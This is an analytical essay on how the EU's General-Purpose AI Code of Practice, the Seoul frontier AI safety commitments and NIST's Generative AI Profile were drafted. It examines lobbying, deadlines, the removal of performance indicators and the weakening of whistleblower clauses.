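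The second draft gave the looser level its own heading, "Additional risks for consideration", and a slightly firmer verb. The mandatory list shrank from six risks to five because the chairs merged automated AI research into the loss of human oversight. Oliver and colleagues kept large-scale discrimination on the mandatory list and defined it in more detail, adding that it covered neither lawful free expression nor deliberate misuse of a model. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, incorrectly write that this draft made discrimination optional.

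Google and Microsoft then argued in their papers to member states that discrimination should move to the optional risks. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw both papers, reports that the two companies used identical wording and concludes that they had coordinated their positions. This is likely, but they may instead have copied the wording from a shared source, such as a trade association's template.

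The third draft made the change they wanted. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a provider now had to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide what was foreseeable. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, also found discrimination and privacy on the optional list, but its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) gives a different explanation, that the drafters had read the AI Act too narrowly.

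The final version still distinguishes between systemic risks, though less sharply than before, although Torchio and Goodger write that it no longer does. The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, among the types of risk that signatories use to identify systemic risks. Every provider must still assess the four specified risks, but discrimination counts as a systemic risk only if the provider's own analysis finds that it is one. The final text is firmer on this point than the third draft but weaker than the first two.

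The rules on serious incidents may also bring discrimination back into the code. If a signatory learns that its model has led to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, it must normally report this within 15 days. That duty applies after the harm has occurred, whereas the mandatory list would have required providers to look for it beforehand.

### Did the companies cause the change?

Discrimination was on the draft code's list of risks that developers had to assess. Two large companies asked in lobbying papers for it to become optional, and the next draft made it optional, but the drafts and papers do not show that the request caused the change. The papers went to member states, and no published document shows that a government passed the argument to the chairs or that the chairs acted on it. The companies may have made the same case in the workshops or in their survey responses,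 but so may others. The second draft drew 336 submissions, and the published totals do not show how many asked for a shorter list of mandatory risks.

Another possible explanation is the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A small, outdated model can also discriminate against job applicants, so on a strict reading discrimination is not specific to advanced models, however serious it may be. The second draft already listed this test first among its criteria for choosing risks, and it described discrimination as a result of a model's tendencies, not its capabilities. The chairs could therefore have noticed the mismatch without Google's input.

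CDT rejects the strict reading because recital 110 of the Act, an introductory passage that explains the law's purpose, lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. A broader reading also makes practical sense because if thousands of businesses build on one model, its biases can spread much further than those of one company's recruitment software.

The legal explanation and the lobbying explanation can both be true. Google and Microsoft argued that the code went beyond the Act, and their lobbying could have persuaded the drafters, or the lawyers advising them, to apply the strict reading. In that case, access would have mattered because it let the companies make their legal argument to them, though the chairs might have accepted the same argument from a law professor who had never attended a workshop.

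After the third draft, civil society organisations protested in an open letter, and eight current and former MEPs expressed "great concern" to the Commission. The final text then gave fundamental rights a firmer place. If the timing is enough to credit Google and Microsoft with the change in March, it is also enough to credit the protesters with the partial reversal in July. Neither sequence is conclusive, but together they suggest that companies were not the only ones who could influence the list.

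Another request matches the text more closely. The unsigned paper in the German lobby register, written between the second and third drafts, asked that companies' duty to check the copyright status of datasets be "subject to 'reasonable efforts'". Corporate Europe Observatory found that the third draft replaced this duty with one to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The request may have influenced the change, but "reasonable efforts" is a stock legal phrase that a drafter softening a duty might choose without being asked.

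The same paper criticised the draft's key performance indicators, which were targets attached to individual measures, and the third draft removed them all. The paper also opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments, but the third draft and the final code kept external assessment. On the day of the code's publication, the technology industry association CCIA Europe complained in its *AI Act* (2025) that the code still placed a disproportionate burden on providers. CCIA Europe had reason to sound dissatisfied if it hoped for further changes, but the external assessments show that its members did not get everything they wanted.

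The Commission holds roughly 150 forms that participants sent to Working Group 2 about the second draft. These should show how many participants wanted discrimination off the mandatory list and why. The Commission also holds workshop minutes, which might show whether providers raised the issue with the chairs. When Carvalho requested these records, the Commission first asked him to limit his request to 15 documents.

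### The threat not to sign

Providers could also apply pressure by threatening to reject the code. Refusals by large companies would have weakened it and embarrassed the Commission. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without those companies the code would be "a joke", and thought the drafters wanted to give providers just enough to make them sign.

Providers could make the code less useful to the Commission by walking away, but other participants could not make a comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest, but its departure did not reduce the number of companies that would follow the code. A campaign group that left mainly gave up its own influence, and several organisations that were equally unhappy stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them.

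Meta criticised the second draft of the code as "regulatory overreach", and in February 2025 its senior lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Google also cast doubt on its participation. About a week after the two companies publicly criticised the code, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised at the Paris AI summit that it would not create "any extra burden".

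*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes Meta's position as a flat refusal to sign. Drafters have no reason to make concessions to a company that has definitely decided not to sign, so a threat to refuse gives a company influence only while it might still change its mind. Google's doubts may therefore have influenced the drafters more than Meta's opposition did, especially as Meta did not sign the final code.

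Nemitz, who had recently retired from a senior post in the Commission, and Oueslati, who works at the AI governance organisation The Future Society, blame the Commission for much of this leverage. In their view, it judged the code's success by whether large US companies signed it, which encouraged those companies to withhold their signatures. They argue that it could instead have given a strict code general validity or imposed its own rules.

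Their argument is legally sound, but using these powers would have taken time and political will. The legal duties underlying the code would soon apply, and the Commission was under pressure from the US government and the companies. Providers had some reason to doubt that it would impose stricter rules. Refusing to sign also had disadvantages for them, so they probably won some concessions by threatening to refuse but could not dictate the code.

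### Who saw the last version?

The most serious allegation about access is that, in the final months, the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz and Oueslati made this allegation on 30 June 2025, ten days before publication. If this is true, these companies could comment on wording that almost 1,000 other participants had never seen. Earlier in the process, everyone could at least read the same draft and respond to it in writing.

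Nemitz and Oueslati do not name the companies, date the meetings or identify a clause that changed as a result. Nemitz is a former Commission official and Oueslati a specialist in the AI Act, so they may well have had good sources, but they were also urging the Commission to resist the companies. Torchio and Goodger partly support their account. People involved in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the process, which had been open, became much less transparent around the time of the third draft. This confirms that the Commission shared less with ordinary participants, but not that it shared more with selected companies.

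Some provisions became weaker before July. The second draft devoted a whole commitment to protecting whistleblowers. The final version still mentions a ban on retaliation against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities, but only as one item in an "and/or" list with others such as staff surveys, so it is no longer a firm duty of its own. Torchio and Goodger overstate the change when they say the final version removed the protection. No public draft appeared between March and July, so outsiders can't tell when the chairs made late changes like this one, or whose comments they had read by then.

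## What did the deadline and the order of drafts change in the EU code?

The AI Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law took effect. The AI Office appointed the chairs on 30 September 2024, which left them seven months. They missed the deadline by almost ten weeks, and the Commission published the code 23 days before the duties it covers began to apply.

### The timetable

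| Version | Published | Time for written comments | Time from comment deadline to next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 21 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days | 55 days |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | 102 days |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | none | |

These are calendar days, and the 27 days for the second draft included Christmas and New Year. The chairs could begin revising before comments closed.

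Participants often had to discuss a draft before they had time to study it. The working groups had four days, including a weekend, to read the first draft before their meetings began, and six days to read the third. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), Working Group 4, which dealt with company governance and incident reporting, met to discuss the second draft on 16 January, a day after written comments closed, so its members could not use what they learned there in their submissions. Member states also started late. The AI Board's steering group on general-purpose AI first met on 27 November, the day before the comment period on the first draft ended.

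The chairs had only three weeks to write the second draft after receiving 354 submissions on the first. Oliver and colleagues warned readers not to treat unchanged passages as settled, because "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". They added that feedback they had accepted might not appear in the final code. An unchanged clause in the December draft therefore does not show that the chairs had rejected objections to it, and a change in the March draft may be a response to a comment from November.

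The AI Office expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came out three weeks later. With comments open until 30 March, the chairs would have had 33 days to finish by 2 May. The European Commission still expected the final code in May, according to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). By the end of March, the Commission's timeline gave the date as "from May 2025".

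The later date of 2 August mattered more. The AI Act allowed the Commission to set the rules itself if the code wasn't finished by then, according to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The AI Office and the AI Board published their adequacy assessments on 1 August, one day before the duties took effect. The delay left companies three weeks to prepare instead of three months. To ease this, the AI Office promised signatories a one-year grace period for models released after 2 August, according to Torchio and Goodger.

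### Structure first, details last

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives three reasons for its lack of detail. The chairs wanted broad agreement on structure and principles first, they had not had time to develop careful, detailed proposals, and they planned to write the details last so they would reflect the latest developments. The third reason makes sense for a fast-moving technology, because a testing method chosen in November 2024 might have been out of date by the following summer. But writing the details last also meant that participants would see the most consequential wording when they had the fewest chances left to object.

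Where details were missing, the first draft had boxes of open questions. The chairs asked what counted as a serious incident, who would be a suitable outside evaluator, and what made a safety framework adequate. These questions let participants influence the code before the drafters had committed themselves. However, participants' answers to general questions are a poor guide to how they will react to a specific clause with a deadline in it.

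The second draft filled many of the gaps and grew from 36 pages to 66. CSIS found it both softer on industry and more prescriptive. As an example of softening, it noted that "signatories will" had become "signatories commit to", which it read as stressing that the code was voluntary. The final chapter uses "commit to" in the broad commitments but "will" in the detailed measures under them.

The chairs had meant to settle the structure first, but it kept changing through to the final code. The safety part had 17 measures in the first draft, 19 commitments in the second, 16 in the third and ten in the final code. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that they had concentrated on "streamlining the structure". By then, participants had spent two rounds commenting on details within a structure that the chairs later replaced. The repeated renumbering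 also makes it hard to follow a clause from one draft to the next. The whistleblower provision, for example, was Measure 19, then Commitment 18, then Commitment II.13, and finally part of Measure 8.3.

The third draft was the first to appear as separate documents. One held the preamble, the objectives and all 18 commitments, and three others held the detailed measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The final code dropped the shared document, leaving three chapters that a company could sign separately, as xAI did. The chairs may not have planned this, since in March they still listed all the commitments together. But separate chapters spared them the work of fitting the parts together, which they had postponed in December for lack of time.

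The AI Office's timetable also left unsettled how many companies the safety rules would cover. The Commission published its guidelines on who was covered on 18 July, eight days after the code. The chairs could not decide this themselves, and from the first draft onwards they designed demanding rules on the assumption that only a few companies would face them. They warned that they might have to rewrite the code significantly if this proved wrong. In a statement issued with the final text, reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter* by the advocacy organisation Future of Life Institute, the safety chairs urged the Commission to revisit the Act's test based on computing power, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

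### Key performance indicators

Key performance indicators (KPIs) were meant to let outsiders check whether a company had kept its commitments. In the first draft, the chairs promised KPIs as the most detailed of three levels, below measures and sub-measures, and planned to attach more of them to more severe risks. Most KPIs were still missing from that draft, which the chairs attributed to lack of time and the draft's general nature. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* asked participants which KPI they would add.

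The second draft had dozens of key performance indicators (KPIs), all labelled "potential" or "preliminary". Some were easy to check, such as giving independent assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a request, or publishing a report on a new model within five days of its release. Others were nearly worthless as checks. One required that a company's assessments of its own safety framework "yield a positive result", which the company could easily arrange because it did the assessing. CSIS said every measure had specific KPIs, but the commitment on serious incidents had none.

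In the third draft, the chairs removed all the KPIs and told participants not to expect them in the final code. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, but did not explain why the code could not have both. Removing the KPIs may have been a concession to companies, because it spared them specific targets. The chairs also had their own reasons to remove them. The KPIs were unfinished by the chairs' own account, and writing good ones for 16 commitments would have taken a lot of work with the deadline seven weeks away.

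Under either explanation, the order of drafting made the KPIs easy to drop. The measures above them had gone through two rounds of comments by March, but participants had seen a full set of KPIs only once. The chairs could remove the KPIs without reopening the rest of the code.

Some of the content of the key performance indicators (KPIs) survived elsewhere. The second draft had KPIs for a board-level risk committee and a chief risk officer. In the final version of the chapter, similar arrangements are among the conditions under which a company is presumed to have assigned responsibility for risk properly. The fixed periods for publishing model reports disappeared. Companies now publish only summaries, and only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. The AI Office still receives the reports themselves, so the changes affected the regulator less than outside researchers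 and journalists, who lost a common set of measures for comparing companies.

### Whistleblowers and companies' checks on themselves

Torchio and Goodger also count "adequacy assessments for providers" among the removals from the final text, but the text keeps a weaker form of these assessments, as it does of the whistleblower protection. In the table, "adequacy" means that a company's safety framework suits the risks of its models, and "adherence" means that the company follows it.

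| Version | Protection of whistleblowers | Companies' assessments of their own frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | reporting channels and "appropriate" protections | adequacy and adherence, every year |
| Second draft | detailed rules on channels, replies and retaliation | adequacy every six months, adherence six months after a model's release |
| Third draft | a commitment not to retaliate | a separate commitment to assess adequacy |
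| Final code | non-retaliation as an example of good practice | adequacy and adherence, at least every 12 months |

The second draft had the most detailed rules on whistleblowers. Companies with more than 50 employees were to set up confidential channels, acknowledge reports within seven days and respond within three months. But these rules mostly restated the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which binds companies whether or not they sign a code. Oliver and colleagues said they had repeated its main duties because various stakeholders had asked them to.

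The third draft cut this back to a ban on retaliation and a yearly reminder of the AI Office's mailbox for such reports, if one existed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, noted that the protections were "seemingly stripped back", so the narrowing began before the final round. Much of the deleted text was duplication, but the remaining text added to the law. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act, whereas the third draft protected workers who told the authorities about systemic risks. For example, the draft clearly protected an engineer who reported that a model seemed dangerous even though the company had followed every rule, while the law protects that engineer less clearly.

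Between March and July, protection from retaliation went from a commitment to an example. The final chapter, as published by the European Commission, firmly requires companies only to "promote a healthy risk culture", and lists non-retaliation as one of seven example indicators of such a culture. The ban did become more detailed, and now names demotion, legal action and negative evaluations as forms of retaliation. Under the third draft, a company that sacked an engineer for reporting a risk would have broken a commitment. Under the final text, it would struggle to show that its risk culture was healthy, and the AI Office could use the sacking against it, but it could point to the other indicators in its defence.

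The chairs have not explained the change, but the reason may have been legal. The second draft based the whistleblower rules on Article 87 of the AI Act, but the final code covers only Articles 53 and 55, and neither deals with whistleblowers. The chairs' statement on publication fits this explanation, since they mention "challenging legal constraints" and name whistleblower protection as a gap in the law. They also recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated reporting channel that allows anonymous contact. They evidently still thought the protection was needed, so they probably weakened the clause for some other reason than a change of mind. It is not known whether lawyers or companies persuaded them.

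The code did, however, keep the requirement that companies assess their own frameworks. The requirement moved from a separate commitment into the one on safety frameworks, which may be why Torchio and Goodger thought it had been removed. A company must reassess its framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or is no longer being followed, for example after a serious incident. It must also record each failure to follow the framework, with the reasons, and plan how to prevent further failures.

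The final version is weaker than the second draft in two respects. The interval for assessing adequacy went from six months back to the 12 months of the first draft. CSIS noted that the AI Act sets no interval, so the chairs were free to choose. More importantly, the second draft would have given the AI Office each adequacy assessment, unredacted, within five business days. The final measure on notifications covers the framework and its updates but does not mention the assessments. The AI Office may therefore see a corrected framework without the company's account of what was wrong with the old one, unless it asks.

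### The last four months

The Commission presented the third draft as the start of the last drafting round and said the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models. Its published timeline put the working group meetings, the provider workshops and a summary plenary in the second half of March. The plenary took place on 28 March, two days before written comments closed. For 102 days after comments closed, most participants had no new text to comment on.

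The loss of transparency that working group members described to Torchio and Goodger also had effects outside the drafting process. In late May, a press report alleged that the Commission was considering a pause in applying the AI Act. Torchio and Goodger attribute the speculation that followed partly to the Commission's silence, and write that the Commission had considered a pause only in case technical standards ran into problems.

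The changes to the code only partly support critics' view that the closed round was a way to make concessions to companies out of public view. If that view were right, the late changes should mostly have favoured companies. The weaker whistleblower clause did. The longer interval between framework assessments may be another example, but the third draft's list of commitments gives no interval, so the change could date from March. Dropping the KPIs was a concession made in the open, since the chairs did it in a published draft and announced the decision. Some changes in the final round went against what companies wanted, including one that gave fundamental rights a firmer place in the risk analysis again. The chairs also kept external assessments, even though several industry representatives had, according to CSIS, objected that mandatory ones would be too burdensome.

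The closed round may also have made a workable compromise possible. The chairs had almost five times as long to revise the third draft as the first, and they used the time to cut the safety commitments from 16 to ten. Negotiating in private also makes trades easier, because a company can accept a clause it dislikes in return for a change elsewhere without defending the trade in public. CSIS had warned before the third draft that a code written "against" industry would be a "void and purposeless exercise". Torchio and Goodger criticize the late concessions but call the result "an acceptable compromise" and note that only one of the largest companies had refused to sign.

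That outcome shows that most large companies could accept the code, but not that they would have rejected one written in the open or that the concessions were needed to win them over. When critics speak of concessions, they partly mean compromises that companies will sign. The approach of 2 August may also have helped the companies, because if they had refused the code in July, the Commission would have had little time to write its own rules. But the companies also had reason to settle, because their duties would begin on that date with or without a code.

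Participants never saw a fourth draft, although there was time for one. In the first round, the chairs collected comments for 14 days and published a revised text 21 days later. Another round of that length would have taken 35 of the 102 days. It might have been hurried, and it would have given companies another chance to lobby, but it would also have let defenders of the whistleblower clause object before the text was final.

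## How were the Seoul commitments agreed?

Only the final text of the Seoul commitments is public, whereas the EU code went through three public drafts. No earlier draft, public consultation or named author has been found in English-language sources, although Korean records or written questions in the British Parliament may contain more. The best evidence about the procedure is what ministers and executives said once the text was final.

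### Who wrote the text?

The two host governments described their role differently. The UK government's press release says that they "secured commitment" from 16 companies, which suggests that ministers persuaded the companies to sign. In the same release, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, gives the companies a larger role, saying that they "established" the commitments in collaboration with the two governments. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, thanked the governments for "developing a framework". Officials may therefore have written a draft and companies commented on it, but phrases from a press release are weak evidence for this.

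The text was almost certainly finished before the summit opened. The press release came out on the first day with statements from executives or advisers of 13 of the 16 companies, which would have taken time to write and approve. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes the event as a two-day "mini summit", held partly online, which left little time to negotiate clauses. The negotiations presumably took place in the six months after the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

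A week before the Seoul summit, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met more than 50 senior business representatives at an event hosted by the trade association techUK. techUK (2024) describes the event as a chance to discuss expectations and hopes for the summit, which is different from commenting on a draft.

Two days after the announcement, the junior minister Saqib Bhatti reported to the House of Commons. According to the debate record, UK Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he said the companies had "signed" the commitments but did not explain who had proposed the wording or what anyone had asked to change. The MPs who replied asked mostly about regulation, health care, copyright and China.

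It is also unclear whether all 16 companies negotiated the text or a few settled it and the others joined. Unlike with the EU code, outsiders can't match any clause to a written request.

### The signatories

Nine of the first 16 companies are American, and the other seven come from five countries, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

| Home country | Companies at signing |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
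| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere |
| China | Zhipu.ai |
| France | Mistral AI |

By December 2025, METR counted four more signatories than the original 16. Two of them are probably Magic and NVIDIA, which have published safety frameworks but were not in the original group. The only change recorded in the update note on the UK government's publication page is the addition of organisations, so the new signatories presumably accepted the existing wording.

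### Where the ideas came from

The British press release says the commitments build on agreements with companies at Bletchley, the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in July 2023, and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which the G7 countries wrote for AI developers. The release does not say which idea came from which text.

The opening of the Seoul commitments probably draws most on the White House commitments. In it, the companies affirm eight "current best practices", including red-teaming, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users to recognise AI-generated images and sound. The White House commitments covered the same subjects, so this part added little for companies that had already made them. The law firm Freshfields compared the two texts in *Seoul Summit sees further developments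 in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) and found that the new element was the global range of signatories.

The eight numbered paragraphs that follow are closer to the safety frameworks of three leading developers. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Google DeepMind was probably preparing its framework while the commitments were being drafted, so either document could have influenced the other.

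Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, explains the idea behind all three frameworks. Under an "if-then commitment", a model that reaches a risk threshold needs specific safeguards, and the developer delays the model if those safeguards are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure ordinary users could not easily get this help.

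The British government knew of the idea well before Seoul. In October 2023 it published a paper on emerging safety processes, and leading companies published their safety policies for the Bletchley summit. Karnofsky notes that participants at the summit explored similar ideas.

The Seoul text adopted the frameworks' main ideas but few of their details. The table compares it with passages Karnofsky quotes from the 2023 versions.

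| Idea | In a company's framework | In the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Levels that trigger action | OpenAI rates models from "low" to "critical" in four risk categories | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| Matching safeguards | Each of Anthropic's safety levels requires stricter security and safeguards than the last | Each company explains how it will choose safeguards |
| Stopping | Anthropic pauses training or delays release if safeguards are not ready | Companies stop "in the extreme", if safeguards cannot keep risks below their thresholds |
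| Tests during training | Anthropic tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) | Companies assess risks during training "as appropriate" |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit OpenAI's evaluation results | Companies explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" |

### Three outcomes and one deadline

The first of the three outcomes, on managing risk, takes up five of the eight numbered paragraphs. In them, companies commit to assess the risks of their models throughout development and use, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain how their safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds. They also commit to set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to keep investing in their ability to do all this.

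The second outcome, accountability, has a single paragraph, in which companies agree to follow the first five commitments, assign roles and resources for doing so, and keep reviewing their internal governance. This makes them accountable mostly to their own management.

Under the third outcome, companies publish how they are carrying out the commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company itself weighs its secrets against the public's interest. Under the last paragraph, companies also explain what part governments, civil society, academics and the public play in assessing risks and checking the framework, though a company could comply by explaining that they play none.

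The safety framework connects these promises. At Seoul, the companies agreed on the topics it should cover, and each company then had about nine months, until the French summit in February 2025, to write its own details. No government or other signatory had to approve the result. For the EU code, by contrast, the chairs wrote one set of details for everyone.

This arrangement made agreement easier because companies did not first have to agree on how dangerous AI was. Karnofsky argues that an if-then commitment can appeal both to people who expect a dangerous capability soon and to people who doubt it will ever appear. The first group expects the commitment to require important safeguards before long, while the second expects it to require little more than testing. This may help explain why Meta and Mistral, which are known for releasing models openly, could sign the same text as Anthropic.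 Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it, so he is not a neutral observer.

A deadline for publishing a document also gave the governments something they could easily check. The promises from Bletchley had been harder to enforce. Four major developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three had not yet given it access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. A company can publish a framework without giving anyone access to a model. The hosts may have considered this, though no official has said so.

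### Did the search for 16 signatures weaken the text?

A text that 16 companies from six countries must accept by a fixed date is likely to be general, because the easiest way to resolve one company's objection to a precise clause is to make the clause vaguer. Some of the wording fits this explanation. For example, the companies' thresholds should align with international agreements "to which their home governments are party", so a Chinese company and an American one can commit to different things by accepting the same sentence. The numbered paragraphs also contain no testing intervals or other figures of the kind found in Anthropic's framework.

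The hosts also had a reason to want many companies from many countries to sign. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak stressed that many companies from many parts of the world had agreed to the same commitments. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory rules, a spokesperson called the commitments "a historic first" and pointed to the range of countries represented. Each refusal would have made the agreement look less impressive, so each company had some bargaining power shortly before the summit. But there is no evidence that any of them used it to weaken a clause.

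The text might have been just as general with fewer signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic specified which safeguards each capability level required, but Google DeepMind decided this case by case. Even an agreement among these three companies alone would have had to leave the question open unless one of them changed its policy. The commitments also cite "the evolving state of the science" as a reason for flexibility.

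Voluntary commitments can evidently be about as general as Seoul's even when every signatory comes from one country. The White House commitments began with seven companies, all American. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments worded similarly to Seoul's, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports. The Chinese example is weaker evidence than the White House one because its text may have been borrowed from Seoul.

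Others saw the Seoul commitments as raising standards, because they spread the leading developers' practices to companies that had none. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said in the British press release that they would promote "broader implementation" of practices like its Preparedness Framework. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the text as a promise to write policies of this kind. The post also expresses hope for a change in the debate, in which people had credited three companies with safety plans and the rest with none. In August 2024, METR likewise found that only three of the 16 companies had published detailed policies before the summit, so the other 13 were promising something new.

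Bhatti told MPs that the companies had agreed for the first time in writing not to develop or deploy models that test their thresholds. This was true of the companies as a group, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already written similar rules for themselves. The Seoul text was slightly firmer than Google DeepMind's framework, which allowed "additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests, instead of a pause. The Seoul text had no such alternative, but it required a company to stop only "in the extreme", and the company set the thresholds itself.

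There is stronger evidence that the frameworks raised the standard than that the number of signatories lowered it. Two of the frameworks were public months before the summit, and their main ideas reappear in the commitments. The evidence for a weakening effect is that the text lacks certain details, but the immature science or the voluntary nature of the promises could also explain their absence. The leading developers may have supplied the ideas while the other companies made precise duties harder to agree.

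### Civil society's place

Civil society organisations appear in the official announcement mainly as supporters. It quotes leaders of METR, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Beijing-based Concordia AI. All welcomed the commitments, and none mentioned helping to write them. The government chose the quotations, so they are weak evidence of what other organisations thought.

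Some of these organisations had influenced the commitments indirectly. METR had introduced the concept of a safety framework, and GovAI lent staff to the British technology department and the AI Safety Institute in 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) does not give the dates or tasks of these secondments. It lists GovAI's work on the summits as supporting an international scientific report, attending the Seoul summit and publishing advice, but does not mention the drafting of the commitments.

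Chris Bryant, who spoke for the opposition Labour Party in the Commons debate, made the clearest complaint about who was missing from the summit. Bryant asked why it had no representatives of the creative industries, where many workers worried about whether they would be paid when AI used their work. Bryant also asked whether AI companies were still "marking their own homework". Bhatti agreed that the commitments were voluntary and said that work with the creative industries was continuing, but did not explain their absence.

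Outsiders had more opportunity to take part after the signing. At the end of the summit, governments said they would develop proposals on severe risks with companies, civil society and academia, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute and GovAI held an invitation-only conference in San Francisco on the companies' frameworks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) of 27 September to a freedom-of-information request says that the conference was primarily for the signatories' own staff and secondarily for specialist researchers.

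A further request produced the names of more than 40 other organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the EU's AI Office. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (7 October 2024) calls them "signatories", evidently a mistake for invited organisations. GovAI reports that 100 people attended and that speakers presented 51 papers.

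These participants could still influence how companies wrote their frameworks, but the commitments were already six months old. GovAI also gave some of the companies feedback on their frameworks. Its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, was by then a vice-chair for the EU code, so ideas could easily pass between the two projects.

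## How did NIST write its profiles?

NIST left a fuller public record than the hosts of the Seoul summit. It published a draft of the Generative AI Profile, invited anyone to comment and posted the comments online. Agency staff and guest researchers then decided what the final text would contain, and no company had to agree to it.

### From working group to final text

NIST began the work before the White House ordered it. It announced a public working group on generative AI on 22 June 2023 (NIST, 2023), four months before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Technical experts from the public and private sectors had until 9 July to apply through a form, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *New NIST Public Working Group to Address Risks of Generative AI* (2023). The group grew to more than 2,500 members, who worked online.

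NIST limited the group to four topics: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracing where a text, image or recording came from). NIST explains in the final profile that the suggested actions mainly address these topics because of that limit. The group's agenda therefore shaped the profile long before anyone saw a draft. Risk thresholds were not one of the four topics, though members could still have raised them under governance. No working group for the EU code had thresholds in its mandate either.

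The executive order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to produce a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a briefing by NIST's chief AI adviser, gives the due date as 26 July 2024. In December 2023, NIST issued a request for information on this and other tasks under the order, which closed in February. It combined the responses with the working group's material in a draft released on 29 April 2024.

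Commenters had 34 days, until 2 June, longer than the EU chairs allowed for any of their drafts. NIST then had 54 days to revise the text. Its Editorial Review Board approved the profile on 25 July, one day before the deadline.

In its request for comments, NIST (2024) refused confidential submissions and promised to post every relevant comment that arrived on time. Anyone can therefore compare a company's written requests with the final text, which is impossible for requests that companies made in the EU's provider workshops. But a developer that wanted to support an objection with unpublished test results had to be willing to make them public.

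### Who held the pen?

The profile credits eight employees and guest researchers: Reva Schwartz, Elham Tabassi, Kamie Roberts, Martin Stanley, Jesse Dunietz, Patrick Hall, Chloe Autio and Shomik Jain. NIST's recommended citation lists the same eight as authors. Schwartz was NIST's principal investigator on bias in AI. Tabassi's briefing lists Hall as an associate, separately from the federal employees, so at least one author was not on the agency's permanent staff.

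These authors worked with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which also runs the parent framework. A separate NIST body, the US AI Safety Institute, was responsible for the most dangerous capabilities. In the same briefing, its director, Elizabeth Kelly, described plans to test frontier models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security. The institute was also preparing its own guidance on severe risks. This division of labour helps explain why the profile treats those risks briefly and covers so many ordinary uses of AI.

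Some organisations could also contribute through the institute's consortium, which had more than 280 members from industry, academia and civil society. One of its working groups dealt with risk management for generative AI.

### What changed between the draft and the final text?

| Feature | Draft, April 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | over 400 | just over 200 |
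| Minimum set | over 315 actions marked "foundational" | none |
| Number of risks | twelve | twelve, some with new names |
| Name of the weapons risk | "CBRN Information" | "CBRN Information or Capabilities" |

The draft figure comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, and the final figure from NIST's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. The release does not explain why NIST cut the list by about half, but the final profile suggests one reason. It promises that future revisions will cover more of the parent framework's subcategories, so NIST had evidently left some out. NIST may also have merged overlapping actions.

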